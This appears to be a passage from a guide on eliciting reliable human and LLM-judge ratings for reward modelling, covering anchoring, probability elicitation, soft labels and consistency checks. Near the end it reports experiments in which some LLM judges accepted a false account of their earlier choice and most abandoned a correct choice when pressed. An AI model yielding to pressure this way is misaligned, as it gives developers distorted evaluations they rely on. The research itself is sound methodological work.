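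Offering a prize for accuracy did no better. In another experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 58 students could win a dinner for two by giving the most accurate answer. The anchor had a similar effect whether the prize was for the question about doctors or for a later one. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the result agrees with other work. Simmons and colleagues (2010), reviewing earlier studies, quote the conclusion that "incentives reduce anchoring very little if at all".

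Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, proposed an exception for anchors that people generate themselves. For example, people asked when vodka freezes may start from the freezing point of water, which they know is wrong, and adjust. Epley and Gilovich argued that effort helps in such cases, so warnings and payments should work even if they fail when someone else supplies the number. If so, a warning might help an annotator who starts from their own rating of the previous item but not one who sees a machine's label.

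The exception has not held up well. *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2024), circulated earlier as *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (2022), reports three replications of key studies behind it, with 653 participants in total. Anchoring replicated well, but the replications found no evidence that warnings changed either kind of anchoring. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists another failed attempt to show that warnings help with self-generated anchors. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons and colleagues also concluded that the distinction between the two kinds of anchor is not fundamental.

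### Recording a judgment before the suggestion appears

When an interviewer asks an analyst what he would have said before seeing an intelligence report, the analyst has to reconstruct an opinion he no longer holds. An annotation tool can avoid this by collecting the annotator's label before showing the machine's suggestion. The annotator may then revise the label, and the tool keeps both answers.

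Annotators give their first answer before they see the model's suggestion for that item, so the suggestion can't have influenced it. Suggestions on earlier items could still have taught them to think like the model. Whether the second answer is better is an empirical question, and comparing the two answers helps to settle it. Suppose that on 1,000 items with known answers, annotators correct 70 of their own errors after seeing the suggestions and abandon 30 right answers. The suggestions have raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, and the developer can see how many errors they fixed and how many they introduced. An acceptance rate alone would not show this.

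The developer should use the first answers to grade the model that made the suggestions. The revised answers may be better for training if they prove more accurate on the items with known answers.

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile. Everyone saw background information and a misleading anchor, but half saw the anchor first. On average, estimates covered 51 percent of the distance from the anchor to the truth when the anchor came first, and 68 percent when it came after the background. Reading the background first therefore seems to weaken an anchor without removing it. Nobody recorded an estimate before seeing the anchor, so the experiment didn't test that remedy.

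Its statistics are also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within the 0.35 to 0.55 range their theory predicted. But their averages and standard deviations give an effect of 0.79, and their test statistic gives 0.76, both well above that range. The preregistration is available only on request, so outsiders can't easily check what they planned. The direction of the effect may well be right, but the paper is weak support for their theory.

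Writing down reasons before giving a score may help for a similar reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment*, found that consumers who rated a service before reviewing it gave more extreme scores, higher for good service and lower for bad, than those who wrote the review first. They found the same pattern in about 7.7 million reviews from Yelp, where the rating comes first, and the film site Letterboxd, where it comes second, although those sites differ in many other ways. Less extreme scores aren't necessarily more accurate, since a terrible reply may deserve the lowest score. Still, a developer who wants written reasons anyway has some grounds to ask for them before the score.

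Having annotators judge an item before they see the suggested label has two drawbacks. Kahneman and Tversky warn that people's own early estimates also act as anchors, so annotators may cling to their first answer even when the suggestion is better. Judging first also takes up the time that pre-annotation was supposed to save. If an independent label takes 60 seconds, checking a suggestion takes 20 and doing both takes 70, then judging first on every item takes longer than working without suggestions. Doing it on only a random fifth of the items lowers the average to 30 seconds per item.

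### When the judge is a language model

The same remedies look easy to apply to language models that act as judges, since a prompt can ask for several estimates instead of one, in the hope that they will balance each other. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this for anchoring and four other biases on six model configurations, including versions of GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models gave a single number in one format and, in the other, five weighted estimates that Jhang combined into an average.

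Of 45 tests fixed in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one of these effects was larger than the smallest effect Jhang had decided would matter, and it was an increase in error. After learning that an event had happened, the open model gpt-oss-120b gave the event a lower probability when asked for five estimates than when asked for one.

In later experiments, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already written changed the same measures by less than 0.1 points. Almost all of the added error therefore came from asking for weights, which changed the model's estimates, rather than from the averaging.

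One of Jhang's examples suggests why extra estimates may add so little. A model was asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club, and it answered 2 percent. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent. The five estimates came from one response and were not independent. They also added no new evidence, which the interviewer's questions about reference classes and extreme outcomes are meant to draw out.

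Other evidence on anchoring in models is mixed. Jhang cites work in which larger models and those trained to reason were less susceptible. Jhang also cites a 2026 study in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models despite step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor. Wu and colleagues argue that anchoring is mathematically unavoidable in models that read text from left to right. Their proof shows at most that earlier text can affect an answer, and gives little indication of how much. Their illustrative minimum of 3.2 nats (a unit of information) can't be right for their own test, because a choice between two anchors carries at most 0.69 nats.

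They also calculate that removing every effect of order would mean running a model on all possible orders, which is impractical for a long list. Ten replies have about 3.6 million possible orders. Comparing two replies takes only two runs, but averaging the results doesn't remove an anchor that appears in both runs, such as a human's earlier score.

The better remedy is to leave such an anchor out of the prompt. A human reviewer can't unsee a colleague's score, but a developer can start the model afresh without it. The developer can then include the score in a second run and compare the two answers. This is the same judge-first design, and for a model it requires one extra run.

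### When a scenario becomes the anchor

Steps meant to counteract an anchor can create new ones. Suppose a reviewer considers scores of 5 and 95 before rating a report that deserves 20. If this pulls the rating a tenth of the way towards their midpoint of 50, the reviewer will give the report 23. Every reviewer who follows the procedure will share this shift, so averaging won't remove it. A three-point error may be acceptable when the procedure weakens a strong anchor, but on items without an anchor it only makes the ratings less accurate.

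Explanations can mislead even without numbers. Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn that people judge an outcome as likely when they can tell a coherent story about it, even if some steps are improbable. A reviewer might explain that a chatbot's reply could lead to a death if a user asks the question, believes the answer, acts on it, goes without help and dies as a result. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a 33 percent chance. Adding another step would lower that chance further, though it may make the story more convincing.

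People tend to make the opposite mistake when something can go wrong in many separate ways. They dismiss each failure as unlikely and expect everything to go to plan, but ten unrelated failures, each with a 5 percent chance, give about a 40 percent chance of at least one. This is why the manual recommends listing them. In red-teaming, a list of different routes to harm therefore deserves more weight than one detailed route.

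The manual recommends countering a persuasive story with an equally coherent one that has the opposite outcome. The student experiment supports asking for both sides, since arguments in one direction moved estimates even when the anchors were supposedly random. But one side is often easier to argue. The car experts gave an average of 2.7 arguments against the high price and only 1.3 against the low one, probably because the low price was closer to the car's real value. Requiring equal numbers would have made the weaker case look stronger than it was. An annotation tool could ask for at least one reason on each side, in random order, and let people add as many as they like.

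A developer could test whether this helps by copying the car experiment's design, giving raters a high or a low anchor, with or without the extra questions. The test would need far more people than the car experiment, which had 15 in each group. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the questions cut the gap between the two anchor groups from 8 points to 4, the developer would need nearly 800 independent ratings in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

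## Asking for ranges and probabilities before a single score

After the expert has gone through the evidence, the interviewer turns their judgment into numbers in the encoding phase. The interviewer asks how likely various values are and leaves the expert's central estimate until near the end, whereas an annotation form usually asks for a single score.

### How the interviewer builds up a distribution

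The main tool is the probability wheel, the disk with an orange and a blue sector. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise starting with a value that is neither extreme nor significant to the expert, such as sales of 1,700 units. The interviewer first makes the orange sector far too small and then far too large, so that the expert's first two choices between the bets are easy. The interviewer then closes in on the probability that sales will be at most 1,700, and does this for five to ten values.

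The wheel works best for probabilities between about 10 and 90 percent, because people can't easily tell one thin slice from another. For rarer events, such as a flaw that one user in a thousand would trigger, the interviewer can offer a bet on ten heads in a row, which has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Poker hands also work if the interviewer knows the odds. The manual gives the chance of a royal flush as roughly 1 in 65,000, but that is the chance of any straight flush, and a royal flush is ten times rarer.

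The interviewer asks about values in no regular order, perhaps 1,700, then 2,900, then 1,000. If the values rose in even steps, the expert could answer each question by adding a little to the previous answer, and an error in the first answer would affect all the others. The interviewer plots the answers but hides the plot from the expert, who might otherwise try to produce a smooth curve.

The interval technique comes next. The interviewer moves a dividing point until the expert is equally willing to bet that the true value is above or below it. In the manual's example, this point, the median, is 230. Splitting each half in the same way gives 200 and 270. The expert should now be equally willing to bet that the value is inside or outside the range from 200 to 270. If not, the interviewer and expert review the answers. The interviewer usually stops there, because each split depends on the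 previous ones and errors build up.

People tend to estimate the outer points of a range by adjusting from the median, and they adjust too little, so the range is too narrow. This is why the manual advises against asking for a median or a likely value first. Staël von Holstein and Matheson mention experiments in which people who gave the median first seemed to show this central bias. They also concede that an expert may think of a likely value before answering any questions, in which case the order of the questions can't prevent anchoring.

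### Four questions instead of an interview

No developer could hold such an interview for thousands of ratings. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) studied a much shorter format in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, then says how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. An older three-point format leaves out the last question and fixes the confidence in advance, for instance by asking for a range with an 80 percent chance of containing the truth.

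Like the encoding phase, the four-step question asks for the extremes before the best estimate. But it involves no bets, and it produces one range rather than the whole curve the interview produces.

Because experts choose their own confidence levels, an analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, give the usual formulas:

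new lowest = best − (best − lowest) × target / confidence

new highest = best + (highest − best) × target / confidence

A reviewer might expect a panel to score the severity of a red-team report between 55 and 80, with a best estimate of 70, and be 60 percent confident in that range. Rescaling the range to 80 percent confidence gives a low of 70 − 15 × 80/60 = 50 and a high of 70 + 10 × 80/60 = 83.3.

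The formulas assume that a range grows in proportion to confidence. This would be right if the reviewer thought every score from 45 to 86.7 equally likely and every other score impossible. If the reviewer's beliefs look more like a bell curve on each side of the best estimate, the 80 percent range runs from about 47 to 85. The difference shrinks as the stated confidence gets closer to the target. A rescaled range can also extend past the end of the scale. With a lowest value of 5, a best estimate of 20 and a confidence of 50 percent, the range would start at −4, so the analyst would have to cut it off at 0.

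Rescaling doesn't correct overconfidence. If the reviewer's "60 percent" range really has a 40 percent chance of containing the panel's score, the rescaled range will be too narrow as well.

### Producing a range or judging one

People seem to be much better at judging ranges than at producing them. In *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found that people were overconfident when they produced ranges for an unknown quantity, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when people estimated the probability that the same ranges contained it. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave ranges they were supposed to be 90 percent sure of, for quantities such as the population of Spain. The same people later gave a much lower probability that their ranges were right, for example, 50 percent.

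Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, explain the difference by how people sample from memory. Suppose a reviewer remembers four similar reports and uses their lowest and highest scores as the range for a fifth. Each of the five reports is equally likely to have the highest score, and the same goes for the lowest, so the fifth falls outside the range two times in five, even though the range feels complete. If somebody else proposes a range, the reviewer can estimate the chance that it contains the new score by counting how many of the four remembered scores fall inside it. That estimate is imprecise but right on average.

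This is a reason to prefer the four-step question, which asks experts to judge the range they have just given. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts, who predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, ranges that should have contained the true value 80 percent of the time did so 68 percent of the time. The second and third studies suggest that the four-step format reduces overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations compared with the three-point format, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be tiny or very large. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* credits the format with reducing overconfidence, which seems fair, though almost a third of the ranges still missed the true value.

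Interviewers can name a value and ask for its probability, or name a probability and ask for the value. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found a slight but consistent advantage for naming the value. Participants gave more accurate answers and contradicted themselves less often, and most preferred this method, which was also slightly faster. Staël von Holstein and Matheson had already recommended it for the probability wheel, because the expert has to think about only one event at a time.

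*More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that asks people to make choices instead of estimating a value directly. In the background, the tool tracks the range their choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments comparing it with eight methods of direct estimation, it greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses. The improvement in accuracy is unusual and could matter for annotation, since annotators who compare replies are already used to making choices.

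### Wider ranges without better guesses

A range can contain the true value more often because it is wider or because it is better placed. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) compared ordinary 90 percent ranges with a format that divides all possible values into intervals. People give each interval a probability, making sure the total is 100 percent, and a program combines the most likely intervals into a 90 percent range.

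| What people estimated | People | Ordinary ranges that caught the truth | Ranges built from intervals that caught the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month's time | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month's time | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

In every experiment, the ranges built from intervals contained the truth more often, but their midpoints were no closer to it. In the experiment on presidents, these ranges averaged 36 years wide, compared with 18 for ordinary ones. If people's errors follow a bell curve, doubling the width of a range that contains the truth 54 percent of the time raises this to about 86 percent, so the extra width is more than enough to explain the improvement.

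Collecting ordinary ranges and stretching them all by the same factor would be simpler, but the factor needed varied between experiments. Assuming bell-curve errors, the figures in the table imply a factor of about 1.5 in the first experiment, 4.4 in the second and 2.2 in the third. These figures support Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), who thinks that no mathematical fix will work consistently because the problem is psychological. Luck may explain some of the variation, since everyone in a temperature experiment was predicting the weather on the same few days.

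The number of intervals also affects the result. When Haran and colleagues divided the same temperature scale into twenty intervals instead of ten, people gave a probability to about 50 percent more intervals. Because each interval was half as wide, their answers covered about a quarter less of the scale. A developer who changes the number of boxes on a form may therefore change how uncertain the annotators appear.

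Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the format widens people's ranges without making them less confident. Someone shown eight boxes may feel obliged to put something in each, even the ones they consider impossible. Hu and Simmons therefore asked everyone for a best guess, had only some people fill in the boxes, and then measured everyone's confidence in their guess the same way.

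In one of their ten experiments, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. On average, they thought their predictions had a 60 percent chance of being within 5 points of the result, but only 38 percent were. Filling in the boxes made this overconfidence slightly worse, raising people's estimates of their own chances by about 4 percentage points compared with people who had only made a prediction. Most of the other experiments also showed an increase, though some showed no effect. Hu and Simmons, who had expected the opposite, conclude that spreading probability over the outcomes tends to reinforce what people already believe.

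They also found the wider ranges that Haran and colleagues had reported, so the two sets of results don't conflict. The width of a person's range and their confidence in a best guess seem to differ. Among the football fans, the width of the range hardly predicted whether people would bet on their own prediction (correlations of −0.05 and −0.11), while their direct statements of confidence predicted it somewhat better (0.28). A developer who wants to know how sure an annotator is of a score should probably ask for a probability directly.

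The interval format may not teach people to be more careful elsewhere either. In the experiment on presidents, people who had already used the intervals gave wider ordinary ranges, averaging 21 years compared with 16 for those who hadn't, but Hu and Simmons couldn't replicate this result.

### Whether the best estimate has to come last

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of question order. The three-point and four-step formats both put the limits before the best estimate, so the difference between them comes from the confidence question. To test order alone, Mandel and colleagues gave everyone the same four questions and asked for the best estimate either first or last. Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head.

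| Experiment | People | Average error, best estimate first | Average error, best estimate last | 80% ranges that caught the truth, best estimate first | 80% ranges that caught the truth, best estimate last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 179 | 22.1 | 20.5 | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| 1b | 217 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 154 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 60.5% | 64.3% |

Asking for the best estimate first didn't make the ranges significantly narrower or less likely to contain the true value. Both groups were overconfident. Mandel and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which Soll and Klayman asked for the median before, between or after the two limits. The order made no difference to how often the ranges contained the true value.

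The best estimates were slightly more accurate when they came last. The difference was significant in only one of nine tests, but pooling the three experiments gives an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.45, though Mandel and colleagues note the risks of pooling one's own experiments. Hu and Simmons found the opposite in an experiment with 1,816 people, where best estimates were about 0.8 percentage points more accurate when they came first (p = 0.047). These results give little reason to think order has a reliable effect on accuracy.

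The participants in the order experiments came from online panels, and many did the task badly. In experiment 2, 286 of the 545 participants failed an attention check. More careful annotators might respond differently to the order of the questions. People who are asked for their best estimate last may also think of it before they give the limits, as the manual warned. In that case, the experiments show only that hiding the question doesn't remove the anchor. The experiments also didn't test the wheel, which asks about many values in no particular order.

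A developer who needs ranges anyway can safely ask for them first. Adding three questions to every item just to improve the best estimate is harder to justify, and Mandel and colleagues point out that other methods with a similar number of questions have improved accuracy much more.

### Using a range when the answer is a rating

Ranges are most useful when a developer has to act on a threshold. Suppose the developer urgently repairs anything that the panel would score above 75 for severity. The reviewer's best estimate of 70 would not, by itself, call for an urgent repair. But if the reviewer is 60 percent confident in a range of 55 to 80, the chance of a score above 75 is about 28 percent if all scores from 45 to 86.7 are equally likely, or 27 percent if the scores follow a bell curve on each side of the best estimate. If the flaw could destroy customers' files, a chance of more than one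 in four is probably enough to justify the repair.

If only the threshold matters, the form can skip the range and ask "How likely is the panel to score this above 75?" This takes one question instead of four. It also names a value and asks for a probability, which worked slightly better in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues. But the answer is of little use if the developer later moves the threshold to 60. Mentioning 75 could also anchor any score the reviewer gives afterwards, so the score should come from somebody else or from a separate session.

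A slider's starting position can be an anchor, because annotators see it before they make a judgment. In the experiments by Mandel and colleagues, every slider started at the lowest value on the scale. Both groups saw this value, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it could have pulled everyone's answers down. A blank line that shows a marker only after the annotator clicks would avoid this.

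### Using a probability when the answer is a choice

An annotator choosing between reply A and reply B can give a probability instead of a range, since the choice has no lowest or highest value. "How likely is it that A is better?" fails the clairvoyance test, but the annotator can instead predict which reply a panel of careful raters would choose.

The wording needs to specify whether the question is about one rater or the majority of a panel, because the answers can differ. If each of five raters independently has a 65 percent chance of preferring A, a majority will prefer A 76 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts individual choices, so the better question is "If we picked one member of the panel at random, how likely is it that they would prefer A?"

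The manual's advice on yes-or-no events also applies. Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn that people naturally anchor on "fifty-fifty" and tend to adjust too little from it. They suggest having the expert describe how each outcome could come about, and showing both probabilities on the wheel. A slider that starts in the middle would reinforce the fifty-fifty anchor.

A few bets can replace the slider. The annotator chooses between winning a prize if the panel member prefers A and winning it if a wheel lands on orange. Suppose they bet on A when the wheel is 20 percent orange, on the wheel at 90 percent, on A at 60 percent, and on the wheel at 70 percent. Their probability that the panel member prefers A is therefore between 60 and 70 percent, so the tool records 65. This also suits people who dislike giving exact numbers. Renooij reports that experts would rather mark a scale than write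 down a probability, because a number implies more accuracy than they feel able to give. If each bet takes five seconds, the four bets add 56 hours of work to 10,000 comparisons.

Such probabilities may be too high. In an experiment by Hu and Simmons, 511 people picked the winners of four football games and said how likely each pick was to be right. The average answer was 69 percent, but only 60 percent of the picks were right. With just four games, one surprising result could have produced much of this gap, but people's stated chances of being right were also too high on average in all of Hu and Simmons's other experiments.

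### What a soft label does to the reward gap

A soft label records the probability itself, such as 0.65 for A. A hard label records only that A won. The usual training method adjusts the reward gap to minimise

loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)],

where y is the label and P is the reward model's own probability that A wins, the sigmoid of the gap between the two scores. The slope of this loss with respect to the gap is P − y. With a soft label of 0.65, the slope is zero when P is 0.65, which happens at a gap of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. With a hard label, y is 1 and P is always below 1, so a larger gap always lowers the loss a little more.

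| Reward gap in favour of A | Loss with a hard label | Loss with a soft label of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.62 | 0.431 | 0.647 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.827 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.757 |

In practice, the gap doesn't grow forever, because developers stop training and the same model also has to fit other comparisons. Hard labels also work well when many people judge the same pair. If 65 out of 100 annotators choose A, the best fit to their hard labels is again a gap of 0.62. A soft label might provide the same information with far fewer annotators.

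How many fewer labels are needed when annotators state probabilities (soft labels) depends on the errors in those probabilities. When the right probability is 0.65, a single hard label of 1 or 0 typically misses it by 0.48. If annotators' stated probabilities typically miss by 0.15, and their errors are unrelated, each soft label can replace about ten hard ones. But if all annotators overstate the probability by 0.10, the average of their soft labels will stay 0.10 too high however many are collected, while the average of about 23 independent hard labels would typically miss by only 0.10.

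Overconfidence makes the fitted gap too large. If annotators were as overconfident as the people who picked football winners, their average probability of 0.69 would produce a gap of 0.80, about twice the 0.38 implied by their actual success rate of 0.595. Even an inflated probability still limits the size of the gap, which a single hard label does not do.

Extreme answers need more caution. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the target gap from 4.6 to 6.9, a bigger step than moving from 50 to 90 percent. Few annotators can tell 99 from 99.9 percent, and Renooij notes that overconfidence is a particular problem near 0 and 100 percent. An answer of exactly 100 percent is a hard label. A tool could record anything above 95 percent as 95, which caps the target gap at 2.9.

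A developer could also soften hard labels without asking annotators anything more, by recording every win as 0.9. This caps the target gap at 2.2, but it treats an obvious win and a near tie the same way. Strength ratings, which developers sometimes collect and then discard, would distinguish the two. To turn "slightly better" into a probability, the developer could show a panel a sample of the pairs with that rating and count how often its members agree with the original choice.

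None of the experiments described here trained a model on the answers, so they can't show whether soft labels produce better reward models. A fair test would give both formats the same number of paid hours. If a soft label takes 50 percent longer, the developer could collect 50 percent more hard labels in the same time, and a reward model trained on the soft labels would have to predict new raters' choices on new pairs better than one trained on this larger set.

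Even a perfectly calibrated soft label would not remove a shared bias, such as a preference for longer replies, because the annotator is predicting the choices of people who have that bias.

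## Checking answers for consistency and weighting them

Someone can state a precise probability without really believing it. The interview ends with a verifying phase, in which the interviewer tests whether the expert stands by the answers. Developers can run similar tests on annotators' labels, then discard the doubtful ones, give them less weight or try to correct them.

### How the interviewer tests the result

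The interviewer draws a curve through the answers, shows it to the expert for the first time and explains what it implies. In an example from Staël von Holstein and Matheson, an expert estimates how many tanks a country will have in use in five years. The answers imply a 27 percent chance of 400 to 600 tanks, a 31 percent chance of 1,000 to 1,200, and only a 17 percent chance of a number in between.

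An odd pattern in an expert's answers is a reason to ask a question before changing anything. The expert may decide that the two peaks look wrong and revise some answers, or may explain that the tank will work either only in the desert, which would mean about 500 tanks, or in the tropics as well, which would mean about 1,100. In that case the two peaks are correct, and smoothing them away would lose information. In another example, an expert gives a new component no chance of running for more than 110 hours between failures, because 110 is the specification and nobody has a reason to exceed it. When the interviewer points this out, the expert allows a 5 percent chance.

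The interviewer then uses bets to check the curve. If the curve gives a 65 percent chance that sales will be at most 1,400 units, the interviewer makes the wheel 65 percent orange and asks whether the expert would rather bet on that sales outcome or on the wheel landing on orange. If the expert has no preference, that point on the curve is confirmed. After confirming a few points this way, the interviewer asks whether the expert would base their own bets on the curve.

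The manual's sample session shows how easily an interviewer can miss an error. The marketing man is equally willing to bet on sales above 1,000 units and on a wheel that is 45 percent orange. The interviewer plots this as a 45 percent chance of sales below 1,000, when it should be 55 percent. Near the end, the interviewer offers the same bet again. The man prefers the wheel at 60 percent orange but is indifferent at 65 percent. These answers are inconsistent, because more orange makes the wheel a better bet, but nobody notices. Software could prevent the first error and catch the second, so this part of the phase should suit an annotation tool.

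Resolving a contradiction is harder. When the marketing man's two answers about high sales conflict, the interviewer tells him that early answers are unreliable and that the later one probably reflects his belief better, and he agrees. The interviewer may be right, but the man's agreement is weak evidence because he had just heard which answer to prefer.

### Four checks for annotators

| Check | What the developer does | What a failure may mean |
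|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | Shows the same item again days later | No settled view, or a close call |
| Reworded item | Asks the same thing in different words | The wording swayed the annotator, or it changed the meaning |
| Swapped order | Shows the same two replies in reversed positions | Position swayed the annotator |
| Known answer | Includes an item with an established answer | Carelessness, a misunderstanding or a wrong answer key |

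For the first three checks, an annotator's consistency is the share of pairs on which both answers match. On a scale from 0 to 100, the developer has to decide how close two answers must be to match, such as within 15 points. The tool should hide the first answer while the annotator gives the second, as the interviewer hides the plot.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days and preferred the same reply 68 percent of the time. This rate was 74 percent for replies they had first called "much better" and 59 percent for those they had called "slightly better", though with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

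If a person prefers reply A on 80 percent of occasions, two separate judgments will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, so a mismatch rate of about a third doesn't mean that a third of the labels are meaningless. If the preference is weaker, at 60 percent, the judgments will match only 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people's choices vary more on close pairs, so low consistency on those pairs isn't necessarily a fault in the annotator.

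How strictly the developer defines a match also matters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that when annotators saw repeated pairs in reversed order, every new rating was within one point of the first. But the scale had only five points, and two ratings picked at random would be that close 52 percent of the time. The result is still reassuring, but it is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. Reversing the order also lets the developer check for position effects and indecision with one repeated item instead of two, but if a rating changes, the developer can't tell which caused it.

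### Why confirming a choice proves little

It would be cheaper to show annotators their choice and ask them to confirm or justify it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this by adapting experiments on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In the best-known of those experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces, then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They missed 87 percent of the swaps.

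Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and asked each to choose the better of two AI replies in 20 comparisons. Immediately after four of these choices, Wu showed participants the reply they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Participants raised no objection to 91 percent of the 200 swaps.

One participant had chosen a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The swapped reply said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Other participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about that choice without noticing the swap.

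The 91 percent figure probably overstates how many swaps people failed to notice. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the reply wasn't the one they had chosen, so criticising the reply didn't count. Eleven people objected to at least one swap, and nine more described the swapping only in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have assumed that they had clicked the wrong button, or not wanted to argue with the website. An annotator who notices an error and says nothing still leaves the label uncorrected, so the result for a developer is much the same.

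The experiment shows that a fluent justification is poor evidence that the recorded label is right. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page displayed only one reply, so participants couldn't compare the two again, and a person can find good things to say about the weaker of two decent replies. Asking for reasons beforehand may still make people more careful. To verify a choice afterwards, the developer should show both replies again, without the earlier answer, and have the annotator choose again.

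In the interview, asking experts whether the final curve represents their judgment has the same weakness as asking annotators to confirm a label. The bets are a better test because they require a new choice. They would be more reliable if the interviewer first set the wheel far from the value on the curve, since starting at the expected answer can anchor the expert's choice.

Language models used as judges need the same care. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. But when Wu correctly stated a model's choice and urged it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give in less often. Still, asking a judge "Are you sure?" may measure how easily it yields to pressure.

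### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic after randomly swapping some of the labels. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies halved when 16 percent of labels were wrong, while for a larger model this happened at 33 percent. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scored the preferred reply higher, hardly changed. With 10 percent of labels wrong, the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

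The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. Suppose reply A scores 2 points more than reply B and so wins 88 percent of comparisons. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, A wins 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 73 percent, which corresponds to a gap of about 1 point. A is still ahead, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change, and a developer who tracks only accuracy won't notice that the gap has halved. Wu could detect even 10 percent corruption statistically, but only by training several models for comparison.

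A smaller gap isn't always harmful, since halving every gap leaves the ranking intact. Wu therefore had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen replies with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50 percent, as expected, because labels flipped half the time contain no information. More worryingly, the corrupted models' own scores for the chosen replies kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer looking at those scores would have seen apparent progress.

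Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30 percent of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30 percent with the smallest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal. The small model then ranked 40 percent of test pairs differently from the uncorrupted model, compared with 23 percent after the clear pairs were swapped. People are also most likely to waver on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen set, whereas annotators who guess will be right about half the time, so ordinary indecision should do less damage.

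The two experiments measure different things. The secret swaps never altered a recorded label, so the 91 percent figure does not measure how many labels in a real dataset are wrong.

### Is there a judgment to recover?

Checks and corrections usually rely on the assumption that the annotator has a judgment and that something distorted it when they reported it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They sort annotators' responses into four types and illustrate the types with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies. They found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points.

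| Type | Cases | One annotator's ratings of the same reply | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude (no real opinion) | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine greeting | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference (formed on the spot) | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the question |
| Measurement artifact (a failure of the task) | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
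| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political opinion | Use for training |

The counts cover only inconsistent responses, so they don't mean that most annotators lack opinions. The types also depend on how the researchers interpreted the content. The researchers classified every inconsistency about generic content, such as a greeting, as a non-attitude, although the annotator may have had a view of the greeting in that conversation.

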